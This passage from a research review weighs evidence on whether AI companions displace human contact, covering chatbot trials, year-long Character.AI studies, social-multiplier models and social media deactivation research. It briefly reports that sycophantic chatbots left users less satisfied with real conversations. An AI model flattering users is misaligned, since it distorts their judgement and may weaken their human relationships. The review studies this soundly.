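| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic or neutral chatbot, within a trial of 1,364 | 3 weeks | – | Same time with others, lower satisfaction with the sycophantic chatbot |
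| Kirk and colleagues | Friendly or unfriendly chatbot, 2,028 people | 4 weeks | No clear difference in social health | No clear difference in social health |
| Fréget and colleagues | Daily personal AI talk or usual habits, 12,365 people | 28 days | Higher with AI talk | More dinners alone with AI talk |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | Replika or word games, 183 people | 21 days | No clear difference | No clear difference in social health |
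| Fang and colleagues | Nine ways of using ChatGPT, 981 people | 28 days | Slightly higher with personal topics | No group without AI |
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, single session | Chatbot, person, YouTube or nothing, 296 people | 15 minutes | Fell with a chatbot or a person | – |
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, week | Daily chatbot or short survey, 676 people who finished | 7 days | Lower straight after chats | – |
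| Li | Chatbot, unknown student or journal, 296 people | 2 weeks | Fell only with a student | – |

Some of the disagreement comes from sample size. The Replika trial ended with 155 people, which gave it an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. To have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.10, the size that Zhao and colleagues found, a simple comparison of two groups would need about 3,100 people. Measuring everyone before and after, as most of these trials did, reduces that number considerably, but not to 155. The Replika result is therefore good evidence against a large effect over three weeks, but almost no evidence against a small one.

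It also matters when researchers measure the effect. Li told 404 Media that people do feel better if researchers ask them right after a chat. Participants in the single-session trial answered at that point, while those in the French trial answered questions about their lives after four weeks. These results don't contradict each other, because a person can enjoy a chat and still eat dinner alone that evening.

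The conditions that the experiments compared with AI varied even more. Chatbots did better than fifteen minutes of enforced silence. They did no better than word games over three weeks or a one-line journal over two weeks, and they did worse than a fellow student. The favourable result may apply to a widower who would otherwise spend the evening in silence, but probably not to a first-year student in a hall of residence.

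It also matters whether people already use AI and what they use it for. Participants in the deactivation trial had built ChatGPT into their routines and lost all of its uses, including help with spreadsheets. Trials that add a daily chat don't disrupt existing routines and can miss displacement that takes months to develop. They can also exaggerate harm, since people who choose to confide in a chatbot presumably do so when it suits them, rather than once a day at a researcher's request.

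The type of conversation may explain some of the harm. In the French trial, people who had daily personal conversations became lonelier. In the ChatGPT trial, personal topics left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones. Kirk and colleagues found slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) among people who discussed their feelings with a chatbot than among people who discussed British government policy. AI could be the cause, but so could going over one's problems every day for a month, with or without AI. To separate the two, researchers would need a group that wrote about the same problems at the same length in a diary. Li's journal group comes closest, but its members wrote only one sentence a day, which left little room to dwell on their problems.

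### Paid volunteers, self-report and blinding

Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to go without AI for $40 a week. This excluded anyone who would have demanded more, perhaps because a chatbot was the best company they had. Payment also affected who stayed. In the fourteen-day group, which could earn an $80 bonus, 86 percent completed the final survey, compared with 74 percent in the one-day group, which could earn $5.71. The researchers got similar results after adjusting for this difference, but the adjustment could account only for characteristics they had measured.

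In the trials that add AI, participants use it only briefly. Those in the ChatGPT trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the month, and the heaviest user averaged under half an hour a day. Five minutes a day can't take much time away from friends. This research includes almost no one who spends whole evenings with an AI companion, and it would be hard to justify assigning anyone to do so.

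Nearly all the results on human contact depend on what participants remembered and chose to report, and the trials give some reason for caution about those reports. In the Replika trial, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike were more likely to say it had helped their relationships, but they did no better on a separate scale of social health. After the deactivation trial, the fourteen-day group reported using AI much less than the one-day group did, but the ChatGPT records showed no significant difference.

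Participants also knew whether they had given up ChatGPT. Researchers in a drug trial can use a dummy pill so that nobody knows who has the real one (blinding), but there is no dummy version of giving up ChatGPT. Someone who has gone without it for two weeks may expect to feel more sociable and answer accordingly. The one-day break was meant to weaken this effect, but people whose access came back after a day could tell they weren't giving up much. Mood did not improve, which counts somewhat against this explanation, because people who were just reporting what they thought a break from technology should do would probably have reported feeling happier too.

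In trials that compare two versions of a chatbot, participants given a flattering version needn't know that others have a neutral one, so awareness of the comparison is less likely to affect the results. However, these trials can't show what happens when someone uses no AI.

Hiding the fact that the partner is an AI would change what the trial measures, because Replika users know they are talking to a machine. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) found across two studies with 492 people that AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when participants believed the AI was human. The deception is also hard to maintain. When De Freitas and colleagues presented a chatbot as a person, only 37 percent of participants still believed this after fifteen minutes.

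Since blinding is impractical, outcomes that people can count are especially useful. Expectations can change how lonely people feel more easily than how many solitary dinners they count. The French trial's count of solitary dinners is therefore stronger evidence of displacement than its loneliness scores, although participants who had read that chatbots isolate people may have remembered eating alone more readily.

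## What happens to people who keep an AI companion for months?

In a year-long study of Character.AI, people who were heavier users at the end of the year spent somewhat less time with other people and were slightly less happy than lighter users. A second year-long study found that loneliness predicted later chatbot use on both of its measures, while chatbot use predicted later loneliness on only one. People in these studies chose their own chatbots and how much to use them, so it is hard to separate the effects of a companion from the traits of the people who keep one.

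### A year with Character.AI

Zhang and colleagues recruited their 1,182 users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. All of them had used Character.AI for more than a month and had talked to at least three of its characters, and half had used it for over a year. Of the 439 who answered the second survey, 108, or about a quarter, had stopped using it within a year or so of the first.

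Those who stayed often grew more personal with their chatbots. Among the 331 who continued, the number whose descriptions of the relationship suggested companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who used the chatbots most intensively at the start were using them more for company and telling them more about themselves a year later, even after accounting for how much they did of each at the start. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such habits may carry over from one product to another. In that study, 110 people who already used AI companions talked to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, they began to see it much as they saw their own companions.

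At the second survey, Character.AI users whose intensity of use was one standard deviation above average reported spending 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person (95 percent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.27). The corresponding figures were 0.14 for companionship use and 0.15 for self-disclosure.

Converting that to minutes takes some guesswork, because people chose one of six answers, from less than 10 minutes a day with others to more than three hours. If their answers varied about as much as their answers about chatbot time, 0.17 standard deviations is a quarter of the step from one answer to the next, or roughly ten minutes a day for someone in the middle of the scale. The direction matches the trial in which regular ChatGPT users met people more often after giving up AI.

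However, "intensity" covers more than time. The scale includes minutes per day, but also whether users feel out of touch without their chatbots and would be sorry to lose them. Part of the link may therefore reflect attachment rather than hours of use.

### Does lost contact explain the lower well-being?

Zhang and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link between chatbot use and well-being runs through contact with other people. Heavier users might be less happy because they see fewer people, or for other reasons. Heavier chatbot use was linked to less contact (−0.17), and more contact was linked to higher well-being among people with similar chatbot use (0.14). Multiplying these two numbers gives the part of the link that runs through contact, about −0.02 standard deviations of well-being. The rest of the link, among people with similar amounts of contact, was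 −0.06.

These numbers are small. The −0.02 would move someone from the 50th percentile for well-being to about the 49th, and the combined −0.08 would move them to about the 47th.

The figures also don't quite support the abstract's claim that lower in-person contact "mainly explained" the links with well-being. Contact accounts for between a quarter and a third of the total. The abstract's wording is presumably based on the remainder, −0.06, not being statistically significant, but that doesn't make it zero, and it is larger than the part that contact explains. Among the 331 people still using chatbots, the remainder was −0.11 and significant. So if heavy use does make people less happy, most of the effect may come from something other than spending less time with people.

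A bigger problem is that chatbot use, contact and final well-being in this calculation all come from the second survey, so it can't show which came first. Suppose one man stops seeing his friends because he prefers a Character.AI character, while another moves to a city where he knows nobody and starts talking to a chatbot to pass the evenings. Both would report a lot of chatbot use and little contact with other people. The question about contact also included classmates and coworkers, so losing a job would both reduce someone's contact and give them more free time for chatbots.

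The first survey had no question about contact that could settle this. The researchers adjusted the final well-being scores for well-being at the start, which removes some of the difference between happy and unhappy people. But they adjusted the estimate linking chatbot use to contact for age, gender, relationship status and time on the platform, not directly for how lonely or unhappy people already were.

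Zhang and colleagues also simulated users' behavior between the surveys. The link with lower well-being was strongest when the simulated use resembled use at the end of the year, and it weakened as the simulated use became more like use at the start. This pattern seems to fit low mood and heavy use occurring together better than damage that builds up over a year, though harm that fades when people cut back would produce the same pattern.

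### Does loneliness come first?

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, dealt with the timing better by asking adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia about both chatbot use and loneliness in each of four surveys over twelve months. This let them check whether people who felt lonelier in one survey used chatbots more four months later, and whether people who used chatbots more felt lonelier four months later.

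In each survey, 26 to 30 percent of participants had used a chatbot socially in the previous four months, according to Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026). Social use included asking for advice on life decisions, so many of these people probably had no AI relationship.

The results depended on how the researchers measured loneliness.

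| Measure of loneliness | Does it predict more chatbot use later? | Does chatbot use predict more of it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes | Yes |
| Low social connection (a broader measure) | Yes | No significant link |

Elizabeth Dunn argues in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that social connection is closer to a stable self-image, which a few months of chatbot use would hardly change. That explanation is reasonable, but the finding that chatbots make people lonelier depends on a single question, which is usually a less reliable measure than several. The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is firmer because it appeared on both measures. Folk and Dunn urge caution because the analyses were exploratory.

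Measuring loneliness after chatbot use still doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it. Someone whose friends are gradually moving away may start confiding in ChatGPT in March and be lonelier by July even if ChatGPT has no effect. Folk and Dunn asked about major events such as breakups and moving house. People who had been through a breakup felt less connected four months later but did not use chatbots more, so breakups at least are unlikely to explain the pattern, though slower changes could.

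If both directions are real, they form a loop in which lonely people turn to chatbots, become lonelier and turn to them more. A strong and common loop should increase use over time, but the average frequency of social chatbot use did not change significantly over the year. The loop may be weak, or it may affect only a few people while others lose interest.

### Who drops out, and who never gets in

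About 63 percent of the Character.AI users did not answer the second survey, nearly all because they were no longer active on Prolific. The odds of returning were about 37 percent lower for users one standard deviation above average in intensity of use, and about 27 percent lower for those one standard deviation happier than average. People who were both happy and heavy users were therefore the least likely to return, and their absence could make heavy use look worse for well-being than it is.

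Zhang and colleagues applied a standard correction, the Heckman method, which uses each person's first answers to estimate their chance of returning and adjusts the results. It can't fully correct for reasons for dropping out that the first survey did not capture, such as a new job that left no time for paid surveys or for Character.AI.

Dropout also makes the raw averages misleading. Life satisfaction averaged 4.99 out of 7 among the 1,182 people in the first survey and 4.41 among the 439 who returned for the second. Those who returned had tended to be less happy to begin with, so the difference overstates any decline during their year on Character.AI.

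Folk and Dunn also lost people. By Hedrih's account, 2,149 adults answered at least one of their surveys, but only 979 answered all four.

Other people never get into such studies. The Character.AI study required more than a month's use, so it would have excluded someone who practised small talk with a character for three weeks, joined a climbing club and deleted the app, or someone who found the characters dull after an evening. A sample of established users leaves out many people whom a companion briefly helped or disappointed, and it may also miss people too absorbed in a companion to bother with surveys.

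### Practice for some people, a replacement for others?

A small average effect could also hide large effects in opposite directions. "How AI companions could deepen social inequality" (Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, *Nature Human Behaviour*, September 2026) argues that companions help people who already have friends and harm people who don't. SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) describes the reasoning. A woman with close friends rehearses a difficult conversation with a chatbot, or uses it to calm down until a friend is free, and then goes back to her friends. An isolated man has nobody to go back to, so the chatbot becomes his company. He gets less practice with people, so his social skills decline and making friends becomes harder.

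The paper offers a framework for organising existing evidence and reports no new trial. The idea has a precedent in work by the social psychologist Robert Kraut, who also co-authored the Character.AI study. In 2002 he and his colleagues reported that internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with plenty of social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with little support. They called this pattern "rich get richer". The competing view, called compensation, is that people who lack company gain most from a technology that provides it.

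One experiment gives some support to the claim about practice. Dunn and her colleagues asked people to think of a hard conversation they needed to have, then had half of them prepare for it with AI and the other half talk to AI about something irrelevant. Those who prepared were more likely to have the conversation, the Association for Psychological Science reports. But everyone in the experiment already had somebody to have a hard conversation with, so the result is little evidence about people who don't.

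The best support for the claim about replacement comes from another study of Character.AI by some of the same researchers, also in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey of 1,131 users, 244 of whom also shared their chats. Overall, more intense use initially appeared to be associated with higher well-being. Among users with few friends or relatives to confide in, it was associated with lower well-being, most strongly among those who came mainly for company. Users who were more willing to share sensitive information also had lower well-being, whereas confiding in people is usually associated with feeling better.

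The inequality argument predicts this pattern, but the evidence comes from a single survey, which makes the same timing problem worse. People with few friends who spend hours with a chatbot may be those having the hardest time. Diyi Yang, whose laboratory ran the study, told Stanford HAI that in many cases people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI", which is a stronger claim than a correlation can support.

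The researchers' categories also don't cleanly separate people who use chatbots for companionship from those who don't. Just under 12 percent of users gave companionship as their main motive, but about half described their chatbots with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner", and more than 80 percent of the donated chats involved seeking emotional or social support. The 12 percent is only about 135 people, and the subgroup with few confidants must be even smaller.

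By contrast, *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which AI companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among the loneliest. Both findings could be right, because feeling lonely is different from having few confidants. Companions might soothe someone who has many friends but still feels lonely, while doing little for someone who has none. Differences between countries and products could also matter, and the Japanese result is also a correlation.

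Even an AI companion that replaces human company can be worth having. According to SmarterArticles, a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika found that 90 percent were lonely, and 30 of the students volunteered that Replika had stopped them thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show what would have happened without Replika. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and there is nothing else. She says nobody yet knows whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people.

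The inequality argument is plausible but still unproven. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) notes that researchers disagree even about whether a lack of human company leads people to AI companions.

If the argument is right, the people who replace human contact with AI would mostly be those with few friends to miss them, while people with many friends would keep seeing them. The harm could then be severe for isolated users but affect everyone else less than the average loss of contact suggests. The main exception would be other isolated people. For example, two lonely neighbours who might eventually have started talking could each stay in with a chatbot instead.

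## How could choices that please each user leave everyone worse off?

Two lonely neighbours who each stay in with a chatbot can both lose out, and so can larger groups, because an evening out is usually worth more when other people come. Each person who stays at home makes going out a little less attractive for everyone else, and some of them may then stay at home too. This feedback could make AI's effect on social life several times larger than its direct effect on each user, and some groups of friends could stop meeting altogether. It would also amplify any benefit, such as AI making people better company. The best evidence, from student halls and social media, leaves the size of the feedback very uncertain.

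### Small decisions

The economist Alfred Kahn named the general problem in *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966). His best-known example was the passenger train to Ithaca, the town in upstate New York where he taught. In good weather most travellers preferred a car, a bus or a plane, and they wanted the train mainly for days when snow stopped everything else. Each traveller chose sensibly on each trip. But the fares didn't cover the cost of the service, so the railway ended it, and travellers had no train when it snowed. They had only ever decided whether to take the train that day, because nobody had asked what they would pay to keep it running.

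Someone who spends an evening with a chatbot is deciding only how to spend that evening. Without anyone having considered it, a few years of such evenings could determine whether their friends are still close enough to help when they get divorced, and whether neighbours still shape one another's habits and views.

The argument doesn't prove that ending the train service was a mistake, since travellers might have valued it at less than it cost to run. Similarly, some groups of friends stop meeting because the members never valued the group much, and friendships are also easier to restart than railways.

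### The social multiplier

A social multiplier is the effect per person when everyone changes, divided by the effect when only one person changes. Suppose AI directly reduces the time each person spends with others by two minutes a day. Suppose also that people socialise less when others are less available, so that each minute lost from the average reduces a person's own time by another b minutes. If b is 0.5, the first two minutes lead to the loss of one more minute, then half a minute, then a quarter, and the total approaches four minutes. In general, the total loss, d, satisfies d = 2 + b × d, so d = 2/(1 − b). If b is 0.8, the total is ten minutes.

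An experiment that gave AI to one person but to none of their friends would find a loss of about two minutes in both cases.

The weight b can also be negative. If three sisters take turns visiting their mother and one starts going less often, the others will probably go more. With b at −0.5, a direct loss of two minutes shrinks to about 1.3 minutes.

*The Social Multiplier* (Glaeser, Sacerdote and Scheinkman, 2002) derives this formula and estimates the multiplier for students at Dartmouth College, which assigned roommates at random. Random assignment matters because people usually choose friends who resemble them, which makes influence hard to distinguish from similarity. For membership of social groups, the multiplier was 1.4 among the eight students on a floor and 2.2 among the 28 in a dormitory. These multipliers correspond to b values of about 0.3 and 0.56, and would turn a direct loss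 of two minutes into a total of roughly three or four. Students who share a building probably affect one another's social lives more than most adults do, so b may well be lower elsewhere.

The same researchers estimated a multiplier of 8.2 for crime across the United States, but said they didn't necessarily believe it. Crime can rise in many places at once for reasons unrelated to people influencing each other. A study comparing AI use and loneliness between whole countries would have the same weakness.

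Some conditions keep the multiplier small. For two friends who see only each other, b = 0.5 gives a multiplier of 1.5 instead of 2. If people respond to others' fixed traits rather than their behavior, the feedback stops after one step and the multiplier is only 1 + b.

A multiplier also can't turn a tiny direct effect into a large one. If three minutes a day of AI company displaced all kinds of leisure in proportion to the time people spend on them, a multiplier of five would raise the loss of socialising from 20 seconds a day to only 100. If all three minutes came out of socialising, the same multiplier would raise the loss to 15 minutes, over two fifths of the average American's daily socialising.

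### How a circle of friends can unravel

A small change can have a much larger effect if it pushes a group past a tipping point. Imagine ten friends who meet on Fridays. The value of an evening out is proportional to the share of the group who go, so it is worth 10 points if everyone comes and 5 if half do. An evening at home is worth 4 points, or 6 with a good AI system to talk to. Each Friday, all ten decide whether to go based on last week's turnout.

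Suppose illness and new babies have cut the turnout to five. Without AI, going out is worth 5 and staying in is worth 4, so the absentees return and everyone ends up with 10. With AI, staying in is worth 6 instead, so all ten stay in and everyone ends up with 6. Each friend chose the better option every week, and AI made every evening at home more pleasant, but they all ended up worse off than they would have been without it.

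This is a collective trap, in which each person chooses sensibly given what others do, yet all would prefer that everyone chose differently. Some research on smartphones and falling births uses similar coordination models.

The friends who don't use AI can end up worst off. Each case in the table starts from a turnout of five, and the number of the ten friends who use AI varies.

| Friends with AI | Who ends up going out | Value to those with AI | Value to the others |
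|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everyone | – | 10 |
| 3 | Everyone | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | The five without AI | 6 | 5 |
| 7 | Nobody | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | Nobody | 6 | – |

If three friends have AI, the other seven still turn up, so the evening out is worth 7 and the three come back. If seven have it, an evening out is worth only 3 to the others, so they stop going. They then have a good reason to get AI too, because it would raise the value of their evenings from 4 to 6, even if they would gladly trade it for the old Fridays. A survey of users at that point would correctly find that AI improves their evenings.

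These numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. The circle has to be in trouble already, because with full attendance an evening out is worth 10 and nobody stays in for a 6. AI makes the circle more fragile, since turnout has to be above six for it to recover, rather than above four. The AI also has to be good enough to tempt people but worse than a full evening out. If it were worth 4.9, the half-empty circle would still recover. If it were worth more than 10, the friends would be better off at home by this measure, even though their Fridays would end.

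The assumption that an evening's value rises in proportion to turnout matters even more. Many people need only one or two friends to enjoy themselves. If an evening out were worth 5 plus 5 times the share who go, an evening with half the circle would be worth 7.5, more than one with the AI, and the circle would recover from any turnout above two.

This outcome also depends on the friends being unable to make a plan. Ten friends can easily agree by text message that everyone will come next Friday, and then nobody has a reason to break the agreement, because 10 is better than 6. A whole town would find it hard to make such an agreement.

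People differ in how much company they need, which makes tipping hard to predict. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 in which one person will riot unprompted, a second will join if one other person is rioting, a third if two are, and so on. All 100 end up rioting. But if the second person needs two others instead of one, only the first person riots. Two circles of friends that look alike could therefore respond very differently to the same AI product.

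### Thinner pools

People can also lose out by meeting fewer new friends and partners, even if they keep their old friends. Two strangers can meet only if both are available. If everyone is 10 percent less likely to be at a party or on a dating app, the number of possible pairs falls by 19 percent, because 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.81. This would hardly matter in a large city, where thousands of people would remain, but in a village with a dozen single people in their thirties, it might remove somebody's only good match.

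The effect depends on who withdraws. If isolated people withdraw first, the main losers are others like them, such as newcomers. If more men than women turn to AI partners, women who are looking for men will have less choice, while the remaining men will have more. The dating pool could also improve for those who remain, because the first to leave might be people who were only half interested in dating.

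Some activities need a minimum number of people. Five-a-side football takes ten players, so if one stays at home with a chatbot, the other nine can't play a full game unless the team has a reserve. A café with a fixed rent may have to close after losing a tenth of its customers, which leaves the rest without their meeting place. As with Kahn's train, such a loss can come suddenly after a long period of no apparent change. These examples are hypothetical and don't show that AI has caused such losses.

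### Social media as a collective trap

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) reports direct evidence of a collective trap in social media, from an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers first asked each student how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked how much the student would need if the researchers were also paying the other participants at the same university to deactivate. Finally, they asked whether the student wanted all the participants, including themselves, to lose access together, and how much they would pay or demand for that. The researchers tied the answers to possible real payments, so careless answers could cost students money.

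| Average for current users, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed when others are asked to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

The $55 figure compares using TikTok with being left out while others use it, and the $24 figure compares using it with being on a campus where almost nobody does. Together, these figures imply that being the one student without TikTok would be a loss worth about $79 to a typical user. If researchers had measured only the first figure, they would have concluded that TikTok made its users better off.

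Non-users disliked the platforms too. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief by the same team, reports that 83 percent of those without TikTok and 56 percent of those without Instagram would pay something for a collective break. Fear of missing out was the most common reason users gave for staying on a platform they wanted gone, cited by 76 percent for Instagram and 40 percent for TikTok. When the researchers asked about map apps, only 5 percent preferred a world without them, so the students didn't simply dislike technology.

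The payment figures are uncertain. Only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study. The collective break would happen only if two thirds of a university's students signed up, and participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of that at about 45 percent. Those who thought the break was more likely valued the platforms even less, so doubt that it would happen probably made the trap look smaller than it is.

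Although 60 percent of TikTok users would pay for a month without it, only 33 percent said they would prefer a world without it. Perhaps a month off with friends is more appealing than losing TikTok for good. Some of the researchers founded Nomo, a company that organises collective breaks from social media, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because fear of missing out is unlikely to push many people towards AI companions. Joining Instagram can keep a student from missing party invitations, but downloading Replika doesn't show them what anyone else is saying to theirs. The pressure would come from friends being less available, as it did for the three friends without AI in the Friday circle. It is probably weaker than the pressure to join Instagram, because someone whose friends stay in can look for other friends.

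### What trials on individuals miss

In most social media trials, one person quits while the people around them keep using it. Felton (2026) considers this the most important limitation of the evidence. Trials of AI have the same limitation. Zhao and colleagues tested a two-week break from ChatGPT, but participants' friends could keep using it, so the trial could not show whether people would meet even more often if everyone stopped.

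In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to deactivate their Facebook accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections and compared them with people who kept theirs. Deactivating freed an average of 60 minutes a day. People spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone, and their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations. The researchers warned that the effects would probably differ if a large share of users quit at once.

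*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used a natural experiment instead. Facebook opened to American colleges one group at a time between 2004 and 2006, and students usually joined in large numbers as soon as they could. Comparing colleges with and without Facebook therefore captures the effect of other students' use as well as a student's own.

The arrival of Facebook worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, equivalent to raising the share with depression from 25 to 27 percent. The harm grew with the number of semesters students had access. It was also greater for those who lived off campus or didn't belong to a fraternity or sorority. These students were more likely to feel left out. The researchers attributed most of the harm to students comparing their own social lives unfavourably with others', a different mechanism from displacement.

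The two effects are almost the same size. If the studies were comparable, that would imply a multiplier of about one, meaning no amplification. But they measured different things in different age groups, and Facebook had no news feed in 2004. The campus study's design could capture spillovers, but the comparison doesn't show that individual-level trials have missed much.

The campus result also has a weakness. As the researcher Dean Eckles points out in *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), Facebook began at Harvard and other elite universities and reached many community colleges last. Students at the first colleges already had worse mental health than students at the last, by about as much as the effect Braghieri and colleagues estimated. If either group is left out, the result is no longer statistically significant. It therefore relies on the assumption that, without Facebook,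 mental health at places like Harvard and at community colleges would have changed by the same amount. Eckles still considers the approach promising because it accounts for other students' use.

Another problem is that people who quit one app may switch to another. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial on individuals, with about 35,000 participants before the 2020 election. Quitting Facebook for six weeks instead of one improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, and quitting Instagram improved it by 0.041. Phone data showed that most of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, went to other apps. Someone who stops talking to a chatbot may likewise open TikTok instead of calling a friend, in which case the friend doesn't benefit.

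Researchers can limit social media for whole groups, so that participants' friends cut back too. A trial in Bradford, England, is randomly assigning entire school year groups, with a target of 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15, according to its trial register entry, ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026). Half the year groups get an app that limits social media to about an hour a day for six weeks, and the others get the app without the limit. Messaging apps such as WhatsApp are exempt, according to the University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study*. The trial runs until May 2027 and will measure the combined effect of a pupil's own limit and their classmates' limits. To separate the two effects and calculate a multiplier, researchers would also need year groups in which only a few pupils had the limit.

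### When one person's use helps others

Spillovers from AI can also be good, for example when it gives human listeners some relief. Suppose an elderly mother calls her son six times a day with the same worry. If she talks to a chatbot instead for four of those calls, he has more patience for the other two. He may even visit more often because the visits are more pleasant. But he may also visit less because he thinks she now has company. In that case, his choice means that AI displaces some of her human contact, even though she used it only as a supplement.

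Friends may also welcome a rest from someone's daily complaints about work. But Gordon-Craig missed the conversations she lost, and if Li is right about the value of giving support, even a tired listener may lose something when the complaints stop.

Practice could have wider benefits, because someone who learns to listen better becomes better company for all their friends. Dunn's experiment on hard conversations offers some support, although being readier to talk doesn't necessarily make someone better company.

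In the Friday circle, such improvement could outweigh the attraction of staying in. AI raised the value of an evening at home from 4 to 6. If it also raised the value of a full evening out from 10 to more than 12, an evening with half the circle would be worth more than 6, so the absentees would return and everyone would be better off than before AI. AI would therefore have to make people more than 20 percent better company to offset making their evenings at home 50 percent better. The multiplier would amplify increases in socialising too, turning two extra minutes into four at b = 0.5.

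It isn't clear that chatbots affect people's company in a similar way. Sycophantic chatbots may even have the opposite effect if the dissatisfaction with real conversations that Ibrahim and colleagues found makes users worse company.

AI could also introduce people to each other. Researchers arranged the pairs in Li's trial, in which texting a fellow student relieved loneliness better than texting a chatbot did. An AI system could arrange such pairs too, for instance by suggesting that two users in the same hall of residence play chess. One successful introduction gives two people companionship, and in the village with a dozen single people it could make up for a smaller pool. But users would have to trust the AI company with their privacy and safety. A company that earns more when people chat with its AI for longer would also have little reason to encourage them to spend time with each other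 instead.

An assistant might even rescue the Friday circle by checking all ten friends' calendars and booking a table, since each of them would go out if they expected the others to come. But group chats already make this possible, and plenty of circles have stopped meeting anyway.

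## Were social ties already weakening before AI?

Americans began spending less time socialising long before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The average fell from 45 minutes a day to 35 over the past twenty years. Young Europeans also meet their friends less often than they used to. There is much less evidence that people have fewer close friends or feel lonelier. The most famous figure, a near-tripling of the share of Americans with nobody to confide in, was almost certainly wrong.

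### *Bowling Alone* and its critics

In *Bowling Alone* (2000), Robert Putnam made the best-known case that social ties had long been declining. He reported that the average American went to about twelve club meetings a year in the mid-1970s and five in 1999. Americans had friends over to their homes 14 or 15 times a year in the late 1970s, but eight times a year in the late 1990s. The share of American adults who said in the General Social Survey that most people can be trusted also fell, from 46 percent in 1972 to 34 percent in 2018. Putnam blamed several causes for the decline, including television.

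Some critics replied that people had only changed organisations. The political scientist Everett Ladd pointed out that many parents who left the national Parent-Teacher Association had joined an independent group at their own child's school, so the association's shrinking membership overstated the loss. Environmental groups had also grown enormously. Putnam answered that many of the new organisations ask only for a cheque, and their members may never meet. His answer doesn't apply to the small prayer, study and self-help groups that the sociologist Robert Wuthnow examined in the early 1990s, because their members do meet. About 40 percent of American adults said they belonged to such a group.

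Other critics pointed to measures that had not fallen. In *The 2004 GSS Finding of Shrunken Social Networks*, the sociologist Claude Fischer compared how often people in the General Social Survey spent an evening with others in the mid-1980s and in 2002–2006. The share who never spent an evening with friends from outside the neighbourhood fell from 10 to 9 percent, and the share who never spent one with relatives fell from 4 to 3 percent. Only evenings with neighbours became rarer, with the share who never had one rising from 25 to 29 percent. *Important Matters in Political Context* (Lee and Bearman, 2017) cites several studies that found no significant change in group membership or informal socialising between 1985 and 2004.

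Part of the disagreement is about how to account for rising education. Graduates join more groups than other people, and the number of graduates grew. Fischer notes that many of the declines Putnam reports appear only after adjusting for this. A graduate in 1998 may have joined fewer groups than a graduate in 1974, while the total number of joiners didn't fall because there were more graduates. For a town that needs ten people to run a youth club, the total matters more. The adjusted figure is better for detecting whether the habit of joining has weakened. If it has, the total will probably fall too once education stops rising.

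The fall in trust is harder to dispute. Even the sociologist Pamela Paxton, who found no general decline in association membership, found that Americans had come to trust each other less.

### Did a quarter of Americans have nobody to confide in?

In 1985 and 2004, interviewers for the General Social Survey asked about 1,500 people to name those with whom they had discussed "matters important to you" in the past six months. McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears, in *Social Isolation in America* (2006), reported that the share who named nobody had risen from 10 to 25 percent and that people gave about a third fewer names. The researchers revised the shares to 8 and 23 percent after the survey organisation found 41 miscoded interviews. Newspapers covered the result widely, and it helped inspire the book *The Lonely American*.

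Fischer argued in 2009 that the 2004 survey had gone wrong. In 2002, the same survey asked people how many friends and relatives they felt close enough to talk to about personal problems. Only 5 percent said they had none, even though the question left out colleagues and family they lived with. Of the people who named no confidant in 2004, 80 percent said elsewhere in the interview that they kept in touch with at least three friends or relatives.

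The rise also appeared among people who are rarely isolated. About 22 percent of married people named nobody in 2004, not even their spouse, compared with about 5 percent in the 1980s. Fischer looked at the 88 people in 2004 who were married, had a postgraduate degree and seemed friendly to the interviewer. Eighteen percent of them named nobody, compared with none of the 102 such people in the 1980s.

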